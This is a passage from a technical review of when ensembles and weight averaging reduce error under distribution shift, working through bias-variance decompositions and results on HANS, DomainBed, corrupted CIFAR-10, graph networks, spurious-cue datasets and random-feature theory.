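HANS is strictly a covariate shift, because the correct label for a pair of sentences never changes. But the shift breaks a shortcut that worked on the training data, as it does in the version of Colored MNIST without label flips. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that models that relied on the shortcut and models that used grammar lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space. The seed seems to affect which of the two strategies a model learns, rather than just adding small random changes to one strategy.

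D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. As Quint (2026) describes it in *Perturb and Correct*, one training pipeline can return models that perform equally well on familiar data but may behave very differently under a shift. The linear example is a simple case, because every value of w₂ fits the training example equally well. As remedies, McCoy and colleagues suggest either models with stronger built-in assumptions or training data that covers more grammatical constructions.

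Quint shows that many such choices remain even in a finished network. The method randomly changes the weights of one hidden layer, then adjusts the next layer by least squares so that its outputs on familiar inputs stay nearly the same. Repeating this gives a set of networks that agree on familiar inputs but can disagree elsewhere. At a new input, the adjustment leaves only the part of the change that it could not cancel using the familiar inputs, much as x⊥ is left in the linear example. Some shifted inputs therefore cause little disagreement.

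### Variation in accuracy is not the same as variance

Jordan measured how much accuracy varies between seeds by training 1,000 networks on ImageNet. The estimated standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points for new images from the ImageNet distribution, 0.071 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. The variance of accuracy was therefore about 57 times higher for the sketches than for ordinary ImageNet images. Jordan leaves the reason open.

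But this is variation in an overall score, not in the predictions for individual inputs. Two models can disagree on many images and still have the same accuracy, if each is right where the other is wrong. Accuracy varies a lot only if models tend to get many of the same images right or wrong together. Jordan separates the two effects with

V_true = [n/(n − 1)] × [V_test − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

Here V_test is the variance of accuracy on a test set of n images, and eᵢ is the share of training runs that get image i wrong. The sum is what we would expect V_test to be if errors on different images were independent. Subtracting it from V_test gives an estimate of V_true, the variance of accuracy on the whole test distribution.

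On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the errors were nearly independent from one image to another. For example, 36.2% of 60,000 networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 percentage points, compared with the 0.145 expected from independent errors.

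The figure of 0.145 implies that the average of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) was about 0.021. On the same scale, the variance of accuracy on the whole distribution was only about 0.0000001 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.000007 even for ImageNet-Sketch. Jordan's results therefore show that errors on different inputs become more strongly linked under a shift, but not how much the variance of individual predictions rises, which determines how much averaging can help.

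### Why bias can dominate even when seeds matter

The HANS results allow a rough calculation of both terms. Suppose the models are fully confident, so that each gives the correct label a probability of 0 or 1. If a share q of the runs is right on some input, the central prediction for squared error is q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). The expected error is their sum, 1 − q.

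For the sentences with subject and object swapped, the mean of q is 0.19, so the expected error is 0.81. The average variance is at most 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.154, which it would equal if q were the same for every sentence pair. It is at least the variance of accuracy, which is 0.17² = 0.029, based on McCoy and colleagues' standard deviation. Variance therefore makes up between about 4% and 19% of the error. Although accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, most of the error is bias, because most of the runs gave the wrong answer.

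Averaging would help little here. If q were 0.19 for every pair, a majority vote of five models would be right about 5% of the time, compared with 19% for a single model.

Whether the bias or the variance rises also depends on the severity of the shift and the choice of loss. In the next table, each model assigns probability 0.99 to one of two labels, and q is the share of models that choose the correct one. The squared error is calculated on the probability of the correct label.

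| Share of models that are right | Squared error: bias | Squared error: variance | Cross-entropy: bias | Cross-entropy: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.042 | 0.154 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 45% | 0.301 | 0.238 | 0.95 | 1.59 |
| 19% | 0.646 | 0.148 | 2.91 | 0.83 |

A mild shift, which lowers the share of correct models from 95% to 80%, adds mostly variance. A severe shift, which lowers it from 80% to 19%, adds only bias. The bias keeps growing as more models fail, but the variance peaks when half of them are correct. Linear regression has no such peak, because its predictions are unbounded.

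At 45%, the same predictions have more bias than variance under squared error, but more variance than bias under cross-entropy. Yang and colleagues used squared error on the corrupted images, so their result may not hold under cross-entropy. The difference in loss functions could be one reason studies disagree about whether bias or variance matters more.

The other reason is the choice of what to redraw. McCoy and colleagues kept both the training set and the pretrained BERT weights fixed, so any error these caused in all 100 models counts as bias. They expect the models to vary even more if pretraining is repeated too. The error on passive sentences looks like almost pure bias in their experiment, but some of it might then turn out to be variance.

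## On which shifted test sets do ensembles lower the error?

Ensembles usually lower the error on test sets with new image styles, new locations or corrupted images. Accuracy often rises by only two or three percentage points, but cross-entropy can improve much more. An ensemble does no better than a single model if all its members rely on the same misleading cue. When the members rely on different cues, averaging can even correct mistakes that every member makes.

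### New image domains

DomainBed is a collection of image benchmarks, including PACS, in which researchers hold out one domain, such as an image style or a location, for testing. For each held-out domain, Ramé and colleagues trained 20 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, with different learning rates, data orders and other settings. Ye and colleagues had found that these datasets contain mostly covariate shift.

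| Accuracy on held-out domains (%) | Single model | Ensemble of 20 | Average of 20 models' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (four image styles) | 85.5 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 77.6 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| OfficeHome (office and household objects) | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 48.3 | 51.0 | 48.9 |
| DomainNet (six image styles) | 44.1 | 47.4 | 46.1 |
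| Mean | 64.6 | 67.1 | 66.8 |

The single model in this table is the one of the 20 members with the highest accuracy on validation images from the training domains. Jensen's inequality does not guarantee that an ensemble beats a model chosen this way, yet the ensemble did so on all five datasets. The reason may be that validation accuracy is a poor guide to which model will do best on a new domain.

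The mean gain of 2.5 points removes only about 7% of the errors. On DomainNet's quick line drawings, for example, accuracy rose from 13.8% to 15.5%. The gain also varies between domains. In a second set of runs, the ensemble scored 55.6% at one TerraIncognita camera location and the single model scored 59.9%, although the single model's score had a standard error of about 4 points.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

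The last column of the table shows weight averaging, which requires less computation than an ensemble at test time. It produces one network in which every weight is the mean of the corresponding weights in the trained networks. Only this network has to be run on each test image, whereas an ensemble of 20 requires running all 20.

Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so it is not obvious why this works at all. Let f(θ) be the prediction for some input with weights θ, and let θ̄ be the mean of the members' weights. For a member with weights θₘ close to θ̄,

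f(θₘ) ≈ f(θ̄) + (θₘ − θ̄)·∇f(θ̄) + a term that grows with the square of the distance

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because the differences θₘ − θ̄ sum to zero. The average prediction therefore differs from f(θ̄) only by the squared term. Halving the distances between the networks cuts this difference to about a quarter.

A simple example is a network with two weights, u and v, that predicts uv. If one model has weights (1.1, 0.9) and the other has (0.9, 1.1), both predict 0.99, and a model with the averaged weights (1, 1) predicts 1. If the weights are instead (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both models predict 1, but a model with the averaged weights (0, 0) predicts 0. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions even when averaging their weights is not useful.

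Ramé and colleagues tested when the approximation holds by training on three OfficeHome domains and testing on the fourth, which contains artworks. A single model scored 62.9%.

| How the 20 runs differ | Weight average (%) | Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar settings, same starting weights | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Similar settings, different starting weights in the final layer | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Very different settings, same starting weights | 56.6 | 64.3 |

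Different starting weights helped the ensemble, probably by making its members' errors less correlated, but hurt the weight average by moving the networks further apart. Very different settings hurt both methods, partly because some settings produced poor models. They hurt the weight average much more, making it worse than the single model.

The highest mean score that Ramé and colleagues report for DomainBed is 68.0%, for a weight average of 60 networks. This is not directly comparable with the 64.6% for single models, because the networks were initialized differently. For the higher score, they used linear probing, which first trains only the final layer, with the rest of the network frozen. Every full run then starts from that layer. With this start, single models scored 65.6%, an ensemble of 20 scored 67.2% and a weight average of 20 scored 67.6%.

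The 60 networks came from three splits of the training data into training and validation images, so averaging them also removed some of the variation due to the choice of training examples. A weight average of five networks already gave most of the benefit, scoring 67.1%.

### Ensembles of averaged networks

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) combine weight averaging with ensembling in *Ensemble of Averages*. They keep a moving average of the network's weights during each of six independent training runs, starting soon after training begins. They then average the logits of the six weight-averaged networks.

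They use moving averages because accuracy on a new domain can jump up and down during training while accuracy on the training domains hardly changes, which makes it difficult to decide when to stop. At one TerraIncognita location, the rank correlation between validation and test accuracy over the course of training was 0.12 for the ordinary network and 0.83 for its moving average. At the other three locations, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 for the ordinary network and from 0.52 to 0.90 for the moving average.

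| Mean DomainBed accuracy (%) | Single model | Ensemble | Moving average | Ensemble of moving averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 67.7 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 70.6 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 76.6 |

The three networks were pretrained on increasingly large datasets: ImageNet, about a billion images, and 3.6 billion images. The gain from an ordinary ensemble grew from 2.8 points with the smallest dataset to 4.1 with the largest, so better pretraining did not make averaging redundant. For the networks pretrained on the two larger datasets, a moving average from one run did better than an ordinary ensemble.

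Arpit and colleagues also argue that an ensemble's expected error on a new domain is strictly lower than an individual model's. They split the expected cross-entropy into bias and variance, treat the bias as the ensemble's loss, and note that the variance is positive. This argument covers only an infinitely large ensemble, but Jensen's inequality extends it to two or more members drawn from the same learning procedure, as long as they sometimes give the correct label different probabilities.

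The argument also depends on whether we average logits or probabilities. Arpit and colleagues define the central prediction as the plain mean of the models' predictions. This is correct for logits, which their ensembles average, but not for probabilities. If A is correct and the two earlier models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), adding the bias and variance around their mean probabilities gives 0.357 + 0.118 = 0.475 nats, but the true expected loss is 0.399 nats.

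A more important limit is that the result concerns cross-entropy, whereas the DomainBed tables report accuracy. An ensemble can improve one while worsening the other. Suppose that each of the three independent models in the earlier majority-vote example gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. Averaging their probabilities then gives the same answers as the vote.

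| Chance that one model is right | Accuracy of three | Cross-entropy of one | Cross-entropy of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 1.42 | 1.07 |

In the second row, averaging makes the predictions less accurate but still lowers the cross-entropy, because the ensemble is less confident when its members disagree. The gains on DomainBed are therefore an empirical finding about those datasets and aren't guaranteed by any theorem.

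### Corrupted images

Much of the early evidence on ensembles under shift came from images with added noise, blur and similar damage. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared deep ensembles with several other ways of estimating uncertainty. They found that ensembles did well under shift, but that adding members beyond about five brought diminishing returns.

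Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, repeated part of this comparison with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. They trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested on CIFAR-10-C at the highest of its five severity levels. The ensemble had four members and averaged their probabilities.

| | Ordinary images: single | Ordinary images: ensemble | Corrupted images: single | Corrupted images: ensemble |
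|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 95.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.545 | 1.682 |
| Calibration error | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.323 | 0.206 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence. If the models were overconfident in every group, their average confidence on corrupted images was about 88% for the single model and about 78% for the ensemble, both far above the actual accuracy.

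The ensemble thus corrected few of the single model's mistakes, but it was less confident in those that remained. Cross-entropy fell by 0.863 nats, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct labels rose by a factor of about 2.4. On ordinary images it rose by a factor of only about 1.09. Accuracy alone would not show this difference, because it rose by similarly small amounts on both test sets, 1.7 and 1.1 points.

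Methods that need less compute did not match the deep ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages one network's predictions with different units switched off, was about as accurate on corrupted images, at 57.8%, but its cross-entropy was higher, at 2.054. BatchEnsemble, which gives each member its own small adjustments to one shared set of weights, had an accuracy of 54.7% and a cross-entropy of 2.357. Its members' predictions hardly differed, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.008 nats, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble.

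In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) replaced each trained network in an ensemble with a distribution over nearby weights, then averaged predictions over those weights as well as over the members. These ensembles did slightly better than ordinary ones on out-of-distribution measures, but often did worse on data like the training data.

### Graph networks that hardly disagree

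Ensembles help much less if their members make nearly the same predictions. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that make predictions about graphs, such as road maps, molecules and social networks. Each layer of such a network combines every node's information with that of its neighbours.

In two large graphs, the shift came from training on the nodes whose neighbours are least densely linked to each other and testing on those whose neighbours are most densely linked. The shift greatly reduced performance. On Artnetviews, a regression task, five-member ensembles explained 60% of the variation in the target on an ordinary test set and 36% on the shifted one. On Tolokers2, a classification task, average precision fell from 0.617 to 0.474.

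An ensemble of five networks assigned the correct answers less than 3% more likelihood than a single network did on the shifted Artnetviews nodes, and less than 1% more on Tolokers2. The errors had grown under the shift, but the members still agreed with one another. Because the members differed only in the seed and other random parts of training, nearly all of the added error counts as bias in this set-up. Drawing new training nodes for each member might have produced more varied predictions.

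Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement between ensemble members to the way these networks smooth their predictions across the graph. All members fit the labels of the training nodes, so they agree there. If their predictions also change little from one node to the next, the members cannot differ much at the nodes in between.

They turn this into a bound on the variance. The energy of a set of predictions is the sum, over all links in the graph, of the squared difference between the predictions at the two linked nodes. For example, a chain of three nodes might have training labels at both ends that every member fits exactly. If a member's prediction for the middle node differs from the average prediction by d, this adds 2d² to the energy on average. The variance at the middle node is the mean of d², so it is at most 0.01 if the members' mean energy is at most 0.02 above the lowest possible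 value.

The bound loosens as nodes get further from the training labels. With nine unlabelled nodes between the two ends instead of one, the limit on their total variance is about 20 times higher. The bound also loosens if neighbouring nodes often have different labels, because a network must then change its predictions sharply to fit them. This agrees with the results on ordinary test sets, where the largest gain in likelihood, about 14%, was on Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes often have different labels.

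Averaging the members' weights generally gave a worse model than any single member, even though their predictions were similar. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, as in the example with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

### One misleading cue

In Colored MNIST, every ensemble member can rely on the same misleading cue, colour. Ramé and colleagues trained 20 networks on it and tested them on the part with reversed colours. A single model chosen on training-domain validation images reached 10.3% accuracy, the ensemble 9.9% and the weight average 10.6%. Averaging had almost no effect, and all three scores were close to the 10% that a model using only colour would get.

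When the single model was chosen by its accuracy on images from the test domain, which is not possible in most real applications, it scored 21.5%. The ensemble stayed at 9.9% because it used all 20 models. A few of them evidently relied less on colour than the others, but averaging them with the rest removed the benefit. *Fishr*, a training method meant to discourage reliance on such cues, reached 58.9% under the same selection rule.

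*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines in more detail when an ensemble can overcome a misleading cue. Hidayat places handwritten MNIST digits on photographs from CIFAR-10. During training, each of the ten digits has its own set of N backgrounds, so a network can learn the label either from the digit or by memorising the backgrounds. Memorising gets harder as N increases. At test time, Hidayat shuffles the sets so that, for example, the backgrounds that were behind 3 are now behind 7.

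The main experiments used a small network trained with squared error. Each result is an average over five versions of the dataset and four training runs on each.

| Backgrounds per digit | One network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |

Ensembles gave a large gain with eight backgrounds per digit (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8 points), and most of that gain appeared with only two members. With one or two backgrounds, nearly all predictions followed the background, and an ensemble did not help. With 32 or more, single networks were already over 91% accurate.

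With eight backgrounds, the share of predictions that matched the background's original digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. Some of the matching predictions must have been correct, since the 88.4% accuracy and the 16.3% add up to more than 100%. The shuffling probably left a few digits with their own backgrounds.

This resembles the example with three voters. With eight backgrounds, a typical network was right on most images, so averaging made a correct prediction more likely. With four, most networks predicted the same wrong digit because they all associated the background with that digit.

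The result depends heavily on the loss used in training. With cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, the largest gain at any number of backgrounds was 5.3 points. At eight backgrounds, Hidayat's reported differences between the two losses imply an accuracy of about 38% for one cross-entropy network and 37% for an ensemble of eight. The 17-point gain comes from one small network, one loss and one artificial dataset, so it does not show how much ensembles usually help against misleading cues.

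A second test used background photographs that had not appeared in training. With four backgrounds per digit, an ensemble of eight networks raised accuracy from 45.7% to 67.6%, a gain of 21.9 points, compared with 4.6 points for shuffled backgrounds. The gain was probably larger because an unfamiliar background does not suggest any particular wrong digit, so different networks make different mistakes.

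When the members vote among ten digits, the correct digit can win even if most members are wrong. If 40% of the members choose the correct digit and the other 60% divide evenly among the nine wrong ones, each wrong digit gets less than 7% of the votes. But if the 60% all choose the same wrong digit, the ensemble is wrong.

### Different misleading cues

Averaging can also help if the members rely on different cues. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with dogs, cows and camels. In the training images, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have spotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model learns to use shape and background, and another learns to use shape and fur. Both are then tested on an image of a brown dog on grass.

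| Score for each label | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of the two models predicts the correct label even though each model alone predicts a wrong one. Both models give the correct label some support because of the animal's shape. The misleading support goes to a different wrong label in each model, so averaging halves it.

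This fits the split into bias and variance. If half of all training runs produced each kind of model, the central prediction would be the last row of the table, which is correct. The individual models' mistakes come from variance, so averaging can remove them. Colored MNIST has only one misleading cue, so the central prediction is wrong.

In their theoretical model, Lin and colleagues assume that each cue independently loses its link to the label with probability p, and then indicates one of the three labels at random. A cue therefore indicates a wrong label with probability 2p/3. If p is 0.9, this is 60%, so a model with the scores in the table would be right 40% of the time. The average of two models with different cues fails only if both cues indicate the same wrong label, which has probability 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, so the average is right 82% of the time.

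The three voters were also right 40% of the time, yet combining them lowered the accuracy to 35.2%. The third label explains only part of this difference. Suppose there are two labels and three models, each with its own cue, which is wrong 60% of the time. A majority vote would again be right 35.2% of the time. But if we average the scores, shape contributes 0.4 to the correct label and each cue contributes 0.2 to the label it indicates. The average is wrong only if all three cues are wrong, so it is right 78.4% of the time. Averaging does better because it keeps the evidence from shape, which a vote discards whenever a model's cue outweighs it.

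These figures depend on the cues failing independently and on every model having learned something about shape. If a shift made all the cues indicate the same wrong label, the average would be wrong.

Lin and colleagues studied WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of CLIP, a pretrained image model, with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. On each of five shifted versions of ImageNet, the averaged model correctly classified a substantial share of images that both original models got wrong. On two of the five, this share was larger than the gain in accuracy over the better original model, so averaging must also have introduced errors on some images that the better model got right.

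The two models in WiSE-FT come from different learning procedures, so averaging them can reduce bias as well as variance, as with mixed architectures. The result does not show that networks that differ only in their random seed would learn cues that differ as much.

The method also works less well if one model is much more confident than the other. If the scores of the model that uses fur were three times as large, the average in the table would be 0.8 for dog, 0.3 for cow and 0.9 for camel, and the method would label the brown dog a camel. Lin and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was overconfident on shifted images. Training it with methods that limit overconfidence raised the accuracy of WiSE-FT by about 1.9 points on average.

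### Combining a standard and a robust model

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, correct for unequal confidence when combining a standard model with a robust one, which is trained to rely less on cues that may fail. The robust model usually does better on shifted data and worse on familiar data. They rescale each model's logits so that its average confidence matches its accuracy on familiar validation data, then average the two models' probabilities. The rescaling needs no data from the shifted distribution.

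The method was tested on 11 natural shifts, such as satellite images from new regions and photographs of different kinds of bear, and on three datasets in which a cue's relation to the label reverses at test time. In one of these three, water birds mostly appear over water in the training images, but the test images include water birds over land.

| Mean accuracy (%) | Standard model | Robust model | Calibrated ensemble |
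|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 88.7 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| Natural shifts | 65.2 | 72.3 | 74.5 |
| Reversed cues | 60.9 | 83.2 | about 75 |

The last row gives accuracy on the worst combination of cue and label. The ensemble figure in that row is calculated from the averages that Kumar and colleagues report for all 14 datasets and for the 11 natural shifts. On natural shifts, the ensemble was more accurate on average than either of its members. With reversed cues, its accuracy fell between theirs on every dataset.

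Their explanation is that a cue can either disappear or reverse. Suppose that on familiar data the robust model assigns log-odds of 1.5 to the correct label and the standard model, using the cue, assigns 2, for a sum of 3.5. If the cue is missing from a shifted image, the standard model contributes 0, and the sum of 1.5 still favors the correct label. If the cue is reversed, the standard model contributes −2, and the sum of −0.5 favors the wrong label.

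Kumar and colleagues prove both patterns under the assumption that the two models' outputs are independent given the correct label. If cues are missing or weakened, the ensemble's error is no higher than that of either model. If the standard model's cue is reversed, the ensemble's error lies between the two.

Calibration raised the ensemble's accuracy under shift only modestly, from 73.1% to 74.7% over all 14 datasets. Choosing the two models' weights to maximise accuracy on familiar data gave only 72.1%, probably because this favours the standard model, which does better on that data. The calibrated ensemble also did better than ensembles of two standard models or two robust ones.

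On the datasets with reversed cues, the robust model alone would have been about 8 points more accurate than the ensemble. Data from the training distribution cannot show which choice is better, because the cue works equally well there whether it later disappears or reverses.

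## Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of four networks takes about four times the resources to train and run as one of them, and the same resources could go into a single larger network. Which of the two has lower OOD risk depends on what we hold equal. If an ensemble and a single image classifier are equally accurate on familiar data, they are usually about equally accurate on shifted data too. If they have the same number of parameters, theory predicts lower risk for the single model, provided that its features are fixed and its regularisation is well tuned. In experiments with fully trained networks, the ensemble has sometimes done better and the single network has sometimes done better.

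### Equal accuracy on familiar data

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether ensembles do better under shift than their accuracy on familiar data would predict. They used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies. They also trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five seeds each, and formed ensembles by averaging the probabilities of four networks at a time. The shifted test sets were re-collected versions of the original test sets (CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2), corrupted versions of both originals, and CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but includes images from ImageNet.

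Among single networks, accuracy on a shifted test set rises almost linearly with accuracy on unshifted data. If single networks with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 scored 82% on a shifted set, an ensemble with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy would have "effective robustness" only if it scored more than 82% on that set. Abe and colleagues found no such advantage. They fitted one line to the single networks and another to the ensembles, and the coefficients differed by at most 1%. They reached the same conclusion when they used cross-entropy and the Brier score, and when they tested ensembles of mixed architectures.

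Averaging still helps under shift, because it raises accuracy on familiar and shifted data together. But on these test sets, whichever is more accurate on familiar data, the ensemble or the larger network, will probably be more accurate on shifted data too. None of the sets contains a cue whose relationship to the label reverses between training and testing, as colour's does in Colored MNIST.

Abe and colleagues also question the idea that diverse predictions give ensembles a special advantage on shifted data. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. The ensemble's uncertainty is then the members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their predictions. For the two models that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), this is 0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42.

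The ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images overall. But at the same average uncertainty, the variance of their predictions was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. This variance equals the gain in Brier score from averaging, so the shift raised that gain only to the extent that it made the individual networks less certain.

One wider network, WideResNet-18-4, had nearly the same Brier scores as an ensemble of four ResNet18s, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. They also improved on a single ResNet18 for many of the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two equally good ensembles.

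This comparison matched the larger network to the ensemble by performance rather than size. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) describes the larger network as four times as wide as one ResNet18. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width, so the larger network would have about 16 times as many weights as one ResNet18, or four times as many as the ensemble. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and that the choice may depend on the available budget.

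### Why widening and averaging can be equivalent

Dern and colleagues study random-feature models, in which only the output layer is trained. Each model has more features (D) than training examples (N), so it can fit the training data exactly. Many sets of output weights give an exact fit, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. The training set is fixed, and each random seed draws new features.

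They prove that the mean prediction over seeds is the same for every D above N and equals the prediction of one infinitely wide model. Widening a model and averaging several models therefore lead to the same prediction, and both remove only variance. The equality holds at each test input, so it holds under any shift. If the infinitely wide model relies on a misleading cue, the infinite ensemble relies on it too.

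With a finite budget, the two differ in how fast the variance falls. For features with a Gaussian distribution, Dern and colleagues give the variance at one input as

V = A/(D − N − 1)

where A depends on the input and the training data but not on D. An ensemble of M models has a variance of A/[M(D − N − 1)], and one model with all MD features has a variance of A/(MD − N − 1). The single model's variance is always lower, because the ensemble pays the cost of fitting N examples M times. The next table shows this for 100 training examples and four members, with A set to 1.

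| Features per member | Variance of the ensemble | Variance of one model with all the features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.0278 | 0.0029 | 9.4 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.00028 | 0.00026 | 1.1 |

Dern and colleagues conclude that ensembles and single models with the same budget are nearly equivalent. Their conclusion fits the last row, where each member has many more features than examples, but not the first. In their random-feature experiments, the members had 200 features and 12 training examples.

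The infinite models are equivalent under mild assumptions about the features, mainly that extreme values are rare. Without regularisation, their predictions are identical. With a ridge penalty, the predictions differ by an amount at most proportional to the penalty. The more important assumption is that the features are fixed, whereas ordinary neural networks learn theirs. Dern and colleagues did find similar errors for ensembles and larger single networks when they trained three-layer networks on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices, but the test data came from the same distribution as the training data.

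### A fixed budget with tuned regularisation

*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result for random-feature models with a ridge penalty. If we divide a fixed number of features equally among K models and choose the best penalty for each K, the expected error rises with K, so one large model is always best. This is because, if we adjust the penalty to keep the bias constant, enlarging the models reduces the variance faster than adding more of them.

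If each member has many more features than there are training examples, the error depends almost entirely on the total number of features, so splitting them among several members raises the error only slightly. If each member has fewer features than there are training examples, it cannot represent the target well, and adding members does not correct this bias.

Ruben and colleagues estimated how the error scales in this second case for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Their exponents imply that using ten times as many features in total would lower the error by about 21% if only the size of the members grew, by about 11% if their size and number each grew by a factor of 3.2, and by close to zero if only their number grew.

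Their theorem assumes that the test data come from the training distribution and that the penalty is optimal for those data. Tripuraneni and colleagues showed that the best penalty can change under a shift. In one experiment by Ruben and colleagues, ensembles came close to the lowest error over a wider range of penalties than single models did. An ensemble might therefore be safer when nobody can tune the penalty on shifted data, though they did not test this.

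### Small networks near the interpolation threshold

In *Reduction of Variance-related Error through Ensembling*, Rath-Manakidis, Hlynsson and Wiskott obtained the opposite result with ordinary neural networks. They trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise. Each ensemble averaged the log-probabilities of six networks trained on the same noisy labels.

| Model | Parameters in total | Test error |
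|---|---|---|
| Six networks of width 6 | 0.60 million | 13.0% |
| Six networks of width 10 | 1.65 million | 11.6% |
| Six networks of width 12 | 2.37 million | 11.2% |
| Six networks of width 26 | 11.09 million | 9.2% |
| One network of width 64 | 11.17 million | 13.1% |

With about the same number of parameters, the ensemble of width-26 networks made 30% fewer errors than the single network. The smallest ensemble matched the single network while using about a nineteenth as many parameters.

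Widths 10 and 12 lie near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit its training data. A network of this size needs nearly all its capacity to fit the labels, including the thousands of wrong ones. The result depends heavily on the random seed, so the variance is high. The formula for random features also gives a peak in variance near the threshold. With 100 training examples, reducing the features from 1,000 to 110 raises the variance a hundredfold. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues found that networks near the threshold gained the most from averaging in absolute terms.

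The variance peak explains why averaging improves small networks so much, but not why they beat a much larger one, since in the random-feature model a single large model would have even less variance. It also does not explain why the best ensemble used networks beyond the threshold. A more likely reason is how the large network was trained. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues trained it with the same settings as the small networks and almost no explicit regularisation, so it could fit the wrong labels. This matches Ruben and colleagues' view that an ensemble of random-feature models can beat one large model only if the penalty is badly chosen. Stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap.

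Another comparison suggests that separate training also matters. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues trained the same set of small networks jointly, as one model, on the loss of their combined prediction. This model usually did worse than the separately trained ensemble but better than the large network. But joint training did best for an 11-layer network of a different type on CIFAR-100. They suggest that joint training makes the networks learn more similar features.

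Giving each member different wrong labels improved the ensemble only slightly, so most of the variance near the threshold came from the random seed. A deep ensemble could therefore remove that variance without new data.

The paper contradicts itself on how correlation affects the gain. The abstract says that averaging helps more when the members are more correlated, but the results section attributes the gains near the threshold to low correlation, citing plots of the correlation and the error reduction. The abstract's statement is probably a slip, because the variance-covariance formula supports the results section. For a given variance, a higher correlation means a smaller gain, so more correlated members could gain more only if their variance were also much higher.

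Rath-Manakidis and colleagues also tested networks of widths 12 and 26 on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 (another re-collected test set) and the ImageNet part of CINIC-10. As they increased the ensemble from one to seven members, accuracy on each of these sets rose linearly with accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the losses were linearly related too. This agrees with Abe and colleagues. But Rath-Manakidis and colleagues trained these networks without label noise, and they report no results for the large network on the shifted sets. So we can only infer that the ensembles' advantage of two to four percentage points would carry over to shifted images.

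### When networks learn their own features

Poor regularisation cannot explain every case in which an ensemble wins. *Pre-training under infinite compute* compares language models trained on only 200 million tokens (short pieces of text), and tunes the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the data for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 nats per token.

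Ensembles of models with 300 million parameters had a lower estimated limit of 3.34. Three such models, with 900 million parameters in total, did better than the limit for a single model of any size. But ensembles of models with 150 million parameters had a worse limit than the single model. As in the random-feature theory, members can be too small for averaging to make up for their bias.

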